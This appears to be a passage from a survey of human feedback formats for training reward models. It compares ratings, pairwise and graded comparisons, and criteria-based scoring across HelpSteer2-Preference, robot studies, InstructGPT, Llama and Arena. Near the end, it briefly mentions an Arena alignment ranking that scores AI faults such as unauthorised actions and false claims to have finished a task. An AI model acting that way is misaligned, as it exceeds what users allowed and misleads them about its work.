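Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers. Human annotators hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI saw two answers to a prompt and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call the two equal.

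Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts, then removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22% with no overall preference. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, although removing disagreements is bound to raise it. They trained large reward models on the roughly 7,000 remaining pairs and on the ratings.

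The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. The test has 2,985 pairs, so each score has a standard error of at least half a point, and the two models are practically tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss makes full use of the annotations.

They got a better result by taking the model trained on helpfulness ratings and training it further on the comparisons. To check whether the comparisons added anything, they repeated this with comparisons calculated from the ratings. They also trained assistants with DPO on each set of comparisons.

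| Comparisons used | Reward model, RewardBench | Assistant, Arena-Hard | Assistant, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 93.0 | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| Calculated from ratings | 92.9 | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Given directly by people | 93.7 | 52.8 | 40.4 |

Comparisons calculated from the ratings didn't improve the reward model, and the assistant trained on them became worse on both tests. Direct comparisons gave better results for the reward model and on both tests, which suggests they contained information missing from the ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had an overall preference for one 45.5% of the time. But even the assistant trained on direct comparisons scored lower on Arena-Hard than it had before that training.

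The 0.8-point difference between the reward models is also uncertain, partly because the researchers used RewardBench to select which version of each model to report. Removing unreliable labels had at least as large an effect. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the best result from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

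Written explanations were the most detailed feedback in the study, but training on them didn't improve the score. A model trained to write the annotators' explanations before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

Ratings made it easier to filter out bad answers, an advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. The rating-trained model usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer could set a fixed threshold. The best comparison-trained model had started its training from the rating model, but its scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no usable zero point. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

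### Ratings and other feedback for simulated robots

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 20 non-experts train simulated robots by judging video clips lasting one or two seconds. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons in one task and better in another. The third task, a backflip, had no standard score, so the researchers judged videos of the results and preferred the best flip learned from ratings.

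Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, although they liked the two formats equally. They gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, and White and colleagues conclude that rating is more efficient. But each comparison covers two clips, so participants got through 17.4 clips per minute when comparing. Comparing took longer per judgement but less time per clip, as it probably did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

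A rating of good or bad contains at most 1 bit, the same as a comparison, so any benefit can't have come from more detailed labels. It could have come from people giving more judgements in the same time, from knowing whether a clip was good in absolute terms, or from the different loss. One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight grades. Scales with three to seven grades worked better than those with two or eight, but each scale had only three runs.

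In simulations with error-free labels, finer rating scales improved one robot's performance but worsened another's. Human inconsistency can't explain the worse performance, since the labels had no errors. White and colleagues suggest that they may have set the boundaries between ratings badly.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of feedback, all of it simulated: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and both scores and comparisons for whole groups of similar situations. Across ten tasks in robot control and driving, other forms of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and the two kinds of feedback on groups generally did best. The researchers say this challenges the belief that comparisons are superior.

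These experiments are weak evidence for preferring ratings to comparisons. To simulate human error, the researchers added similar amounts of noise to both, but people may judge more accurately when they compare, which is the main argument for comparisons. They also trained on ratings with a squared-error loss and on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss differed as well as the feedback format. Demonstrations and corrections came from robots that had already learned the task, and a human evaluator might not be able to match them.

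The accuracy of the learned reward was a poor predictor of how well the robot performed. In one task, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward but the robot still performed poorly, while in another the correlations were low and the robot did nearly as well as an expert. Higher scores on RewardBench, such as those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, therefore don't guarantee that a reward model will train a better assistant.

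### The same labels with a different loss

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained on the same human ratings with two losses, White and colleagues' and a new one. Because only the loss changed, any improvement must come from better use of the same information. The ratings came from eight people, who rated clips of simulated robots, typically 100 per task, and chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12.

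White and colleagues' loss divides the range of predicted scores into bands and pulls every clip towards the middle of the band for its grade. This treats clips with the same grade as equally good, though the evaluator didn't say they were. The new loss uses only the order of the grades. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks them by predicted score, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. Robots trained with the new loss learned faster and performed better in both tasks, so this gain came from interpreting the ratings more cautiously.

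In simulations, the new method also matched or beat three comparison-based methods, even though each comparison covered two clips but counted as only one judgement. However, the new method also collected labels on a different schedule and chose clips differently, so the feedback format was again only one of several differences.

HelpSteer2-Preference provides a similar test, using graded human comparisons of AI answers. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 and tried different ways of using these values in training.

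| How the Bradley–Terry loss uses the degree | Trained from scratch | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Subtracts it from the score gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplies the loss by it | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When the reward model was trained from scratch, the degree of preference helped only if it multiplied the loss. Subtracting it from the difference in scores can penalise a correct prediction heavily. If the model scores a "much better" answer (degree 3) 1 point above the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31. Multiplying by the degree raises the loss to 0.94, while subtracting the degree raises it to 2.13. Multiplying also reduces the influence of slight preferences, which Wang and colleagues say contain more annotation errors. The degree may therefore have helped mainly by indicating which labels were more reliable.

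*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by strength of preference, using signals such as response times, and fits the Plackett–Luce model to the predicted score gaps. An extra item with a score of zero sits at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the model being trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. As in Kharyal and colleagues' method, only the order matters, so *ResponseRank* assigns no numbers to strength of preference.

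The choice of loss matters for rankings too. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model could work better in practice than fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same rankings. Splitting loses a little information in theory, but it depends less on how people rank, which may explain the result.

The same paper reports that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models are both fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett–Luce is less so. Suppose W and Y each beat X 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts an even match between W and Y, but if W's win rate against X rises to 99.9%, it predicts that W will beat Y 91% of the time.

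Only limited evidence from human feedback shows that richer labels help because of the information they contain. The strongest evidence is that payments revealed trade-offs that choices didn't when two systems differed on three prompts, and that comparisons improved a reward model already trained on ratings. The gains in Liu and colleagues' study also came from information, but a simulated crowd supplied the labels. The improvements in Kharyal and colleagues' study came from the loss alone. HelpSteer2-Preference found that graded comparisons helped a model trained from scratch only when used with a suitable loss. Most of the other experiments changed both the labels and the loss, so we can't tell how much of their gains came from each.

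The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can matter more than the form of the feedback. Wang and colleagues used the same reward model to train one assistant with PPO and another with REINFORCE, two reinforcement learning algorithms. The PPO assistant scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard and the REINFORCE assistant scored 85.0. This difference was five times as large as the one between direct comparisons and comparisons calculated from ratings. The REINFORCE assistant wrote longer answers, which may have influenced the AI judge, but it also did much better on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. A developer who already has graded labels can try other losses and algorithms without paying for new annotations.

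## Simulations that mix ratings with comparisons

The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons. The two formats complement each other. Ratings place all the answers roughly on a shared scale but are too coarse to separate two good ones. A comparison can separate them, but only if the developer knows which two to compare, because forty answers form 780 pairs and 703 of them include neither of the best two.

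A developer with a limited budget therefore has to decide how much to spend on each format. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with simulated judgements of items whose true scores are known.

### One latent score behind both formats

To combine the formats, an analyst needs a model in which the same latent score produces both kinds of judgement. One way is to treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold of acceptability. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, do this for ratings that are simply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down:

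P(thumbs-up for W) = Φ(a × [u(W) − t])

P(W beats X) = Φ(b × [u(W) − u(X)])

Here u is the latent score, t is the threshold, and a and b measure how accurate ratings and comparisons are. Multiplying the probabilities of all the judgements gives a single likelihood, so every rating and every comparison helps estimate the same scores.

Comparisons also link items in a way that ratings alone do not. In Goldberger and Rudi's example, an evaluator prefers A to B and C to D, and then B to C. The table shows approximate estimates after each step, using the comparison accuracy from their simulations and a scale on which the average item scores 0.

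| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A beats B and C beats D | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| After B also beats C | 2.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.3 |

The last comparison didn't involve A or D, but it changed both their estimates. A's rose because A had beaten B, which now looks better, and D's fell because D had lost to C, which now looks worse. A thumbs-up for B would now raise all four estimates, whereas before any comparisons it would have changed only B's. After a longer series of comparisons, rating one item can reverse the estimated order of two others.

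Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, present a more general family of models called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), which also covers numeric ratings and graded comparisons. The probability of a rating v for item W is proportional to

g(v) × exp(v × [u(W) − t])

The function g sets which ratings are possible and how common each would be for an item whose score equals the threshold t. The analyst estimates t together with the scores. For a comparison with X, u(X) replaces t and another function replaces g. If only two answers are possible, the comparison model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

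Fageot and colleagues prove that, in SCoRa, raising W's rating while nothing else changes never lowers W relative to the threshold, and making a comparison more favourable to W never shrinks W's lead over the other item. An extra rating raises W relative to the threshold only if it is higher than the model predicted, so a 7 lowers an item predicted to get an 8.

They also prove that adding, removing or changing one judgement can move the scores only by a limited amount, so a few careless or malicious evaluators can do only limited damage. The limit is tighter if the analyst assumes in advance that scores lie close to the average, but the scores then fit the data less closely. No such limit exists if ratings can be arbitrarily large.

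Similar models exist for rankings. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) combines grant reviewers' scores and rankings in one likelihood. The model allows a reviewer's ranking to contradict their own scores, as some NIPS reviewers' rankings did.

### When a mixture beats either format

In Fageot and colleagues' first simulation, mixing ratings with comparisons brought no benefit. They gave 100 items normally distributed scores, assumed that a rating and a comparison take equal effort, and chose items and pairs at random. They then measured the correlation between estimated and true scores. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split did about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

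The next simulations changed several conditions at once. A few items had extreme scores, each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and errors on the best items counted far more than other errors. The program collected ratings first and used them to choose pairs that probably contained good items. Under these conditions, a mixture of ratings and comparisons consistently did best. In one experiment, where the items also belonged to five known groups, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did almost equally well.

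That experiment had an unrealistically large budget, enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and the gains were smaller with smaller budgets. The scores were also so spread out that a single item usually carried most of the weight in the accuracy measure, so the result mainly reflects how well a method scores the very best items.

Part of the gain could also have come from choosing better pairs, since the program had no ratings to guide its choice when it used only comparisons. Fageot and colleagues checked this by using an initial round of comparisons to choose the later pairs. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, so the ratings themselves seem to have helped.

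### Choosing the next question

Goldberger and Rudi study how to find the best k items on a small budget, for example to draw up a shortlist. They measure the loss as the total quality of the true best k minus that of the k items selected, so selecting an item that is almost as good as the right one adds little to the loss.

Their algorithm keeps an estimate of every item's score and of how uncertain it is. After each judgement it updates these and sets a cutoff q such that, on average, k items should lie above it. In its simplest version, the expected cost of misplacing items is

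(sum over selected items of the expected shortfall below q) + (sum over the other items of the expected excess above q)

An item adds most to this cost if its score is close to the cutoff or very uncertain. For every possible rating and comparison, the algorithm calculates how much the answer should reduce uncertainty, including uncertainty about items linked by earlier comparisons. It then calculates how much the expected cost would fall, divides that by the price of the question, and asks the question with the highest result. With 40 items, it chooses from 820 questions each time.

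The simple version chooses too many ratings, a mistake Goldberger and Rudi say they made themselves. Ratings, unlike comparisons, give information about the average quality of all the items. Learning that every item is 1 point better than expected makes each score less uncertain, so the formula counts it as useful, but it doesn't change which items are best. Goldberger and Rudi's solution is a cutoff that moves with the items near it. If every item rises by 1 point, so does the cutoff, and the formula gives no value to learning about the average. A developer who also wants to know whether even the best answers are acceptable needs that information, and would have to value it separately.

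Ratings dominate early because they provide a little information about every item while using less of the budget. In the main simulations, the first rating of an item uses 1 unit of the budget and removes about 32% of the variance in the item's estimated score. The first comparison uses 2 or 3 units and removes about 25% for each of the two items.

Later, ratings give little information about the leading items because nearly all of them get a thumbs-up. The second- and third-best of 40 items would typically get a thumbs-up 96% and 93% of the time, while the better of the two would win a direct comparison about 63% of the time. For the same budget, comparisons give about seven times as much information as ratings about the gap between these two items, even if each comparison uses as much of the budget as three ratings.

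With 40 items, a shortlist of two and a comparison cost of 3, the algorithm spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings. It spread them almost evenly at first, then concentrated them on the leading items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparing items near the cutoff.

For the last part of the budget, 5% in this case, the algorithm switches to the knowledge gradient, which picks the question expected to improve the selection most right away. This works well at the end, but earlier it can get stuck because it assigns no value to a question whose answer can't change the current selection, and a single yes-or-no answer often can't change it.

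### Results on a limited budget

The simulations had 10 to 160 items and a budget of 4 units per item. Each rating used 1 unit and each comparison used 2 or 3. Ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. The table compares other methods with the full algorithm across 24 settings.

| Method | Loss compared with the full algorithm |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as large |
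| Comparisons only, at a cost of 2 | About the same |
| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | Larger in 22 settings, by up to 29% |
| Knowledge gradient, with the main rule when it gets stuck | Larger in 23 settings, by up to 281% |

Ratings added little when each comparison used 2 units of the budget. When each used 3, the loss from using only comparisons grew by 57% to 167%, while the full algorithm's loss grew by 43% to 88%. At 3 units each, the budget for 40 items allowed only 53 comparisons, so each item appeared in fewer than three on average. The versions restricted to one format or to a fixed schedule still used the algorithm to choose items and pairs, so they don't show how well a developer would do without it.

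Annotation projects usually send out work in batches, which makes the algorithm less effective because it can't use each answer to choose the next question. Dividing the budget into 32 rounds increased the loss by 5% to 8%, while dividing it into four increased the loss by 31% to 145%.

### Human judgements of images on one scale

*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) fits a single model to people's ratings and comparisons of images and videos. The model assumes a linear relationship between ratings and the scores from comparisons. It also estimates a ratio c, the standard deviation of the noise in ratings divided by that in comparisons. The ratio was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos, 1.24 for one large image collection and 0.8 for another, so ratings were noisier than comparisons in the first two sets and less noisy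 in the third.

They recommend comparisons if c is above 1 and ratings if it is below 1. By the earlier calculation for many near-equal items, comparisons are better per judgement only if c is above about 1.25. But time also matters. In the collection where c was 1.24, people took 3.4 seconds per comparison and 7.7 per rating. At those speeds, comparisons are better per second whenever c is above about 0.83.

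Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also ran simulations with these times and the same noise ratio. With about 4,600 seconds of work, the typical error was 0.28 for ratings, 0.20 for comparisons and 0.21 for a mixture. The mixture was no more accurate than comparisons alone, but its comparisons formed two disconnected groups that only the ratings linked.

The same thing happened with real data from Shah and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages from photographs. The comparisons were too disconnected to use alone, but adding them to the ratings reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.39. The combined estimate used more judgements, so this isn't a test of value for money.

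Developers of AI systems have a similar problem, since evaluators rarely compare answers to different questions. Ratings could make those answers comparable, but only if evaluators use the scale the same way for a question about ibuprofen as for one about income tax. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) fits separate scale and noise parameters to each dataset because rating scales and evaluators' consistency vary between studies.

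Newer image studies similarly use ratings and comparisons for different purposes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated and compared the appearance of the same images. Comparisons did better on all four measures of consistency, and the researchers anchored the scale with ratings on which the experts agreed. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), observers first rated images on a four-level scale and then compared only the pairs that the ratings left unclear. This reduces the number of comparisons, but they can't correct a rating that put an image on the wrong level.

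### Costs and noise that simulations assume

A simulation can't measure how noisy each format is or how much effort it takes, because the researchers choose those values. In the simulations where mixing helped most, a comparison took at least three times as much effort as a rating. The people who trained White and colleagues' robots took only about 1.6 times as long to make a comparison as to give a rating, and the image judges compared faster than they rated. The ratio may be higher for long answers, because a comparison can require reading two of them. But Fageot and colleagues point out that comparing a new answer with one the evaluator has already read may add little work.

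Goldberger and Rudi's accuracy figures are also high for comparisons. They imply that judging two items side by side halves the noise in the perceived difference, while the largest reduction estimated from Shah and colleagues' experiments was 39%. Less accurate comparisons would make ratings more useful, but cheaper comparisons would make ratings less useful, so the net effect of more realistic values is unclear.

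Earlier work on choosing formats adaptively also found that the best choice depends on the evaluator. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposed asking for whichever type of feedback was expected to be most informative. In its simulations, demonstrations of good behaviour were most useful at first and comparisons later. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations were most informative when the simulated person made few errors, but comparisons gained an advantage when the person made many. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also takes into account how much effort each format requires and how likely the person is to answer in it.

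Wrong assumptions about accuracy can increase the loss even when evaluators are better than expected. Goldberger and Rudi tested their algorithm with ratings that were right 85% of the time and comparisons that were right 90% of the time, but set it up for accuracies of 75% and 85%. The loss was 41% larger with 80 items, and 74% larger with 160, than when the algorithm used the true figures. Good items collected several thumbs-up quickly, so the algorithm became overconfident about them and started comparing them before enough of the others had been rated.

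Making half the evaluators strict and half lenient had little effect, but each judgement in that test came from a different evaluator. If one strict physician rated a whole block of answers, the errors would be less likely to cancel out.

Goldberger and Rudi's model takes three inputs: how often a comparison of two random items matches their true order, how often a rating is correct, and what share of items get a thumbs-up. A developer can estimate these with the kind of trial that Shah and colleagues recommend, using items of known quality.

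## What deployed feedback systems collect and what they use

Developers who train assistants on human judgements often collect more detail than they use. The papers on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 describe both what people recorded and what was used in the training loss.

| System | What people recorded | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|
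| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers, ratings from 1 to 7, yes-or-no questions about faults | The implied pairs, without ties |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Graded comparisons | Plain comparisons, without the weakest preferences |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Graded comparisons, safety labels | Comparisons with a margin for the degree, plus the safety labels |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Graded comparisons, edited answers | Pairs and orders of three, without the slight preferences |

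### InstructGPT's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used rankings to collect comparisons faster and split them into pairs for training, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million. It encouraged contractors to tie answers of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training. Contractors also rated each answer from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss didn't use these ratings.

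When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training answers that didn't carry over to new ones. Pairs from one ranking aren't independent, and each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them, so the model could adjust its weights to the same answer eight times. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking together in one training step. For a ranking of K answers, the loss is

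loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × (sum over all pairs of ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(better) − r(worse)))])

This also saves computation, because the model scores each of nine answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues say accuracy on new data improved a lot but don't give the size of the gain.

The overfitting is consistent with the theory that splitting full rankings gives the right scores when data is unlimited. With limited data, a large neural network can memorise answers it sees repeatedly. The fix may have introduced another problem, because dividing by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same influence, although by the earlier calculation a ranking of nine, once split, is worth three times as many independent comparisons as a ranking of four.

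The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data and hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.45 and 0.55. The unscreened group's higher agreement is surprising because the screening test partly measured agreement with the researchers' own rankings, but the two groups may have judged different answers. The figures don't separate short rankings from long ones, so they don't show whether people ranked nine answers less reliably than four.

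### Anthropic's early preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers chat with a model that offered two answers at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful answer or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one, and recorded how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight.

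On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Bai and colleagues had selected workers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, rather than for agreement, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. They didn't expect workers to check facts much, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

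Even so, plain choices were enough to train a reward model that predicted choices well. For the model trained only on helpfulness data, the gap between two answers' scores closely matched how often workers preferred the higher-scoring one, so the gap could be read as a win rate.

### Llama 2's margins and safety labels

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons. Annotators marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested how often each predicted the annotators' choices on new helpfulness or safety pairs, respectively.

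| Degree recorded by the annotator | Helpfulness model correct | Safety model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The steep fall in accuracy suggests that annotators used the strong labels for larger or clearer differences. If the degree were unrelated to the size of the gap, as in Xu and colleagues' model, the reward models should have been about equally accurate in every row. More careful annotators may also have used the strong labels more often, which would produce some of the same pattern.

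Meta used the degree by subtracting a margin m from the score gap in the loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))]

A stronger preference gets a larger margin, so the model has to score the two answers further apart to reach the same loss. Meta's researchers report that adding the margin improved the helpfulness model, especially on clearly different answers. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with small margins (63.0%) and large ones (62.9%).

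The margin had a larger effect on the scores. Suppose annotators prefer W to X 73% of the time and every vote, in either direction, carries the same margin. The ordinary loss gives a gap of 1 between the two scores. A margin of 1 raises the gap to 1.6, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.5, at which point it reflects the developer's choice of margin more than the annotators' opinions. In Meta's models the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change in the scores.

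The safety annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, so with preferences alone an unsafe answer would have counted as the good one. In another 47% both were safe. Adding a loss term based on these labels raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught, at a fixed cut-off, from 73% to 90%. The model's accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

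A large gain at the cut-off makes sense, because the labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack. But the result doesn't include a matching figure for safe answers wrongly flagged, so a general downward shift in the scores could explain part of the gain.

Comparisons also became less informative as Llama 2 improved. With each new batch of data, annotators judged the two responses negligibly different, or were unsure which was better, in a growing share of pairs.

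### Llama 3's filter

For Llama 3, Meta again asked for four degrees of preference but removed the margin from the training loss because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew. Meta instead used the degrees to select data, keeping only pairs in which one answer was rated "better" or "significantly better", and trained on those as plain comparisons.

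Discarding close calls also makes the fitted gaps larger. Suppose, following the threshold theory, that people say "better" or stronger only when they perceive a difference of more than 2 units. Among the remaining pairs, a 73% preference then looks like an 85% preference, and the fitted gap grows from 1 to 1.7. A gap of 3 grows to 4.7. The order and rough proportions stay the same, so this distortion is probably less harmful than one that depends on an arbitrary margin.

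For some prompts, annotators also revised the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The edited answer was then ranked first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. Ranking the edited answer first assumes that editing helped, since the procedure didn't include a new comparison with the original. Pairing an edited answer with its original also breaks the condition under which Pukdee and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry training safe, because the winner is made from the loser. But unlike the other formats, a correction shows the model what a better answer looks like.

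Lambert writes that the most common practice is still to reduce degrees of preference to a chosen and a rejected answer, and that using the strength of preference has helped some models but has not become standard.

### Public voting on Arena

The votes that Aiyer and Shao cite come from Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes, fewer than three per user.

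Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, which would otherwise affect the fitted scores, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. Their standard errors are valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The corrected scores still depend on which models are on the site.

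*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes. By August 2026, the text leaderboard alone had more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models, according to the Iranian news report *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (Mehr News). LMArena (2026), the company that runs the site, reported over 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month in January 2026. Even if those users had cast all the text votes, they would average fewer than two each. That is far too few to learn one person's tastes, let alone to estimate strength of preference from repeated votes on the same pair.

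Ranking the leading models takes many votes because their scores are so close. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings for mid-October, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507. On the usual Elo scale, an 18-point lead means winning about 52.6% of the time. Such a lead would reach two standard errors after about 1,500 direct votes between the two models. The top ten models had between about 4,900 and 84,000 votes each, with margins of error from 9 points down to 3.

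The "both are bad" button adds an absolute judgement to the comparison, so Arena's votes can show how both kinds of judgement change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

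In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to please, but their preferences between the two models hadn't shifted. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues identify voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people. They also had no access to the text of the prompts, although the trend toward harsher votes remained when they controlled for language, topic and difficulty.

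This is the clearest evidence from a deployed system that comparisons stay consistent over time even when absolute judgements shift. An old label and a new one may reflect different standards, as with the eye doctors who graded the same images nine years apart.

The drift can also be corrected, because it affected most models in the same way. Chen and colleagues estimated it from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who collects grades could do the same by including a fixed set of old answers in every batch.

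### Scoring by written criteria

An evaluator can check an answer against a list of written requirements, one at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might check whether the answer says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, says it can weaken the patient's tablets, offers an alternative, and avoids dangerous claims. W meets all four requirements, X three, Y one and Z none. The totals give the same order as the physician's ranking, and the record also shows which requirements each answer missed.

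Someone still has to make a cardinal judgement about how much each criterion counts. If W also contained one dangerous claim, it would still meet three criteria and tie with X, which no physician would accept. The developer can, however, set the weights once for many answers.

InstructGPT's labellers answered 11 specific yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it made things up or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because labellers had to guess how people would use it. OpenAI used the 11 questions to evaluate models, not to train the reward model. Several of the faults were so rare that the researchers couldn't find significant differences between models.

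OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Separate scores for each criterion would also have helped because, unlike a finished ranking, they can be reweighted to suit new priorities.

For Llama 3, Meta had earlier versions of the model score some of the programming answers 0 or 1 on each of two criteria, correctness and style. Keeping only answers with full marks at first made the trained model worse, because it removed too many difficult problems. Meta then revised the answers to the hardest problems until they passed. In a separate check of general data quality, scores from the reward model often disagreed with Llama's scores on stated criteria, and using both found more of the good examples than either alone, so an overall preference and a list of criteria seem to pick up different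 things.

Arena has also moved in this direction. In 2026 it added a factuality index, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* describes a later addition, an alignment ranking based on faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. In IT之家's list for general text preferences, Claude Opus 5.5 came second and no OpenAI model made the top ten. The two rankings probably differ in their tasks as well as their criteria, but a model's place clearly depends on what the ranking measures.

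It is hard to tell how far developers have replaced overall preferences with criteria in training. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases of preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference.

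Public information suggests that specialists spend much of their time writing. The linguists and native speakers who worked on Llama 3 mostly wrote open-ended prompts, and Lambert says that the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and creating difficult tasks. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without asking anyone for a preference.

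### Why pairwise comparison spread

Developers mostly give practical reasons for using comparisons. Chiang and colleagues wanted a task that needed no shared standard, and OpenAI wanted to collect comparisons quickly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers often reduce judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer because such data are easy to train on.

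Habit also played a part in the choice of pairs. OpenAI's team followed the company's earlier work on summaries, Meta took Llama 2's basic loss from InstructGPT, and Llama 3's annotation process was similar to Llama 2's. The four systems' use of pairs is therefore much weaker evidence in favor of pairs than it would be if four teams had each chosen them after testing the alternatives.

Trying a new feedback format is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Data that don't fit the existing training software often become outdated before anyone can use them. A developer might therefore keep using comparisons even if another format were somewhat better.

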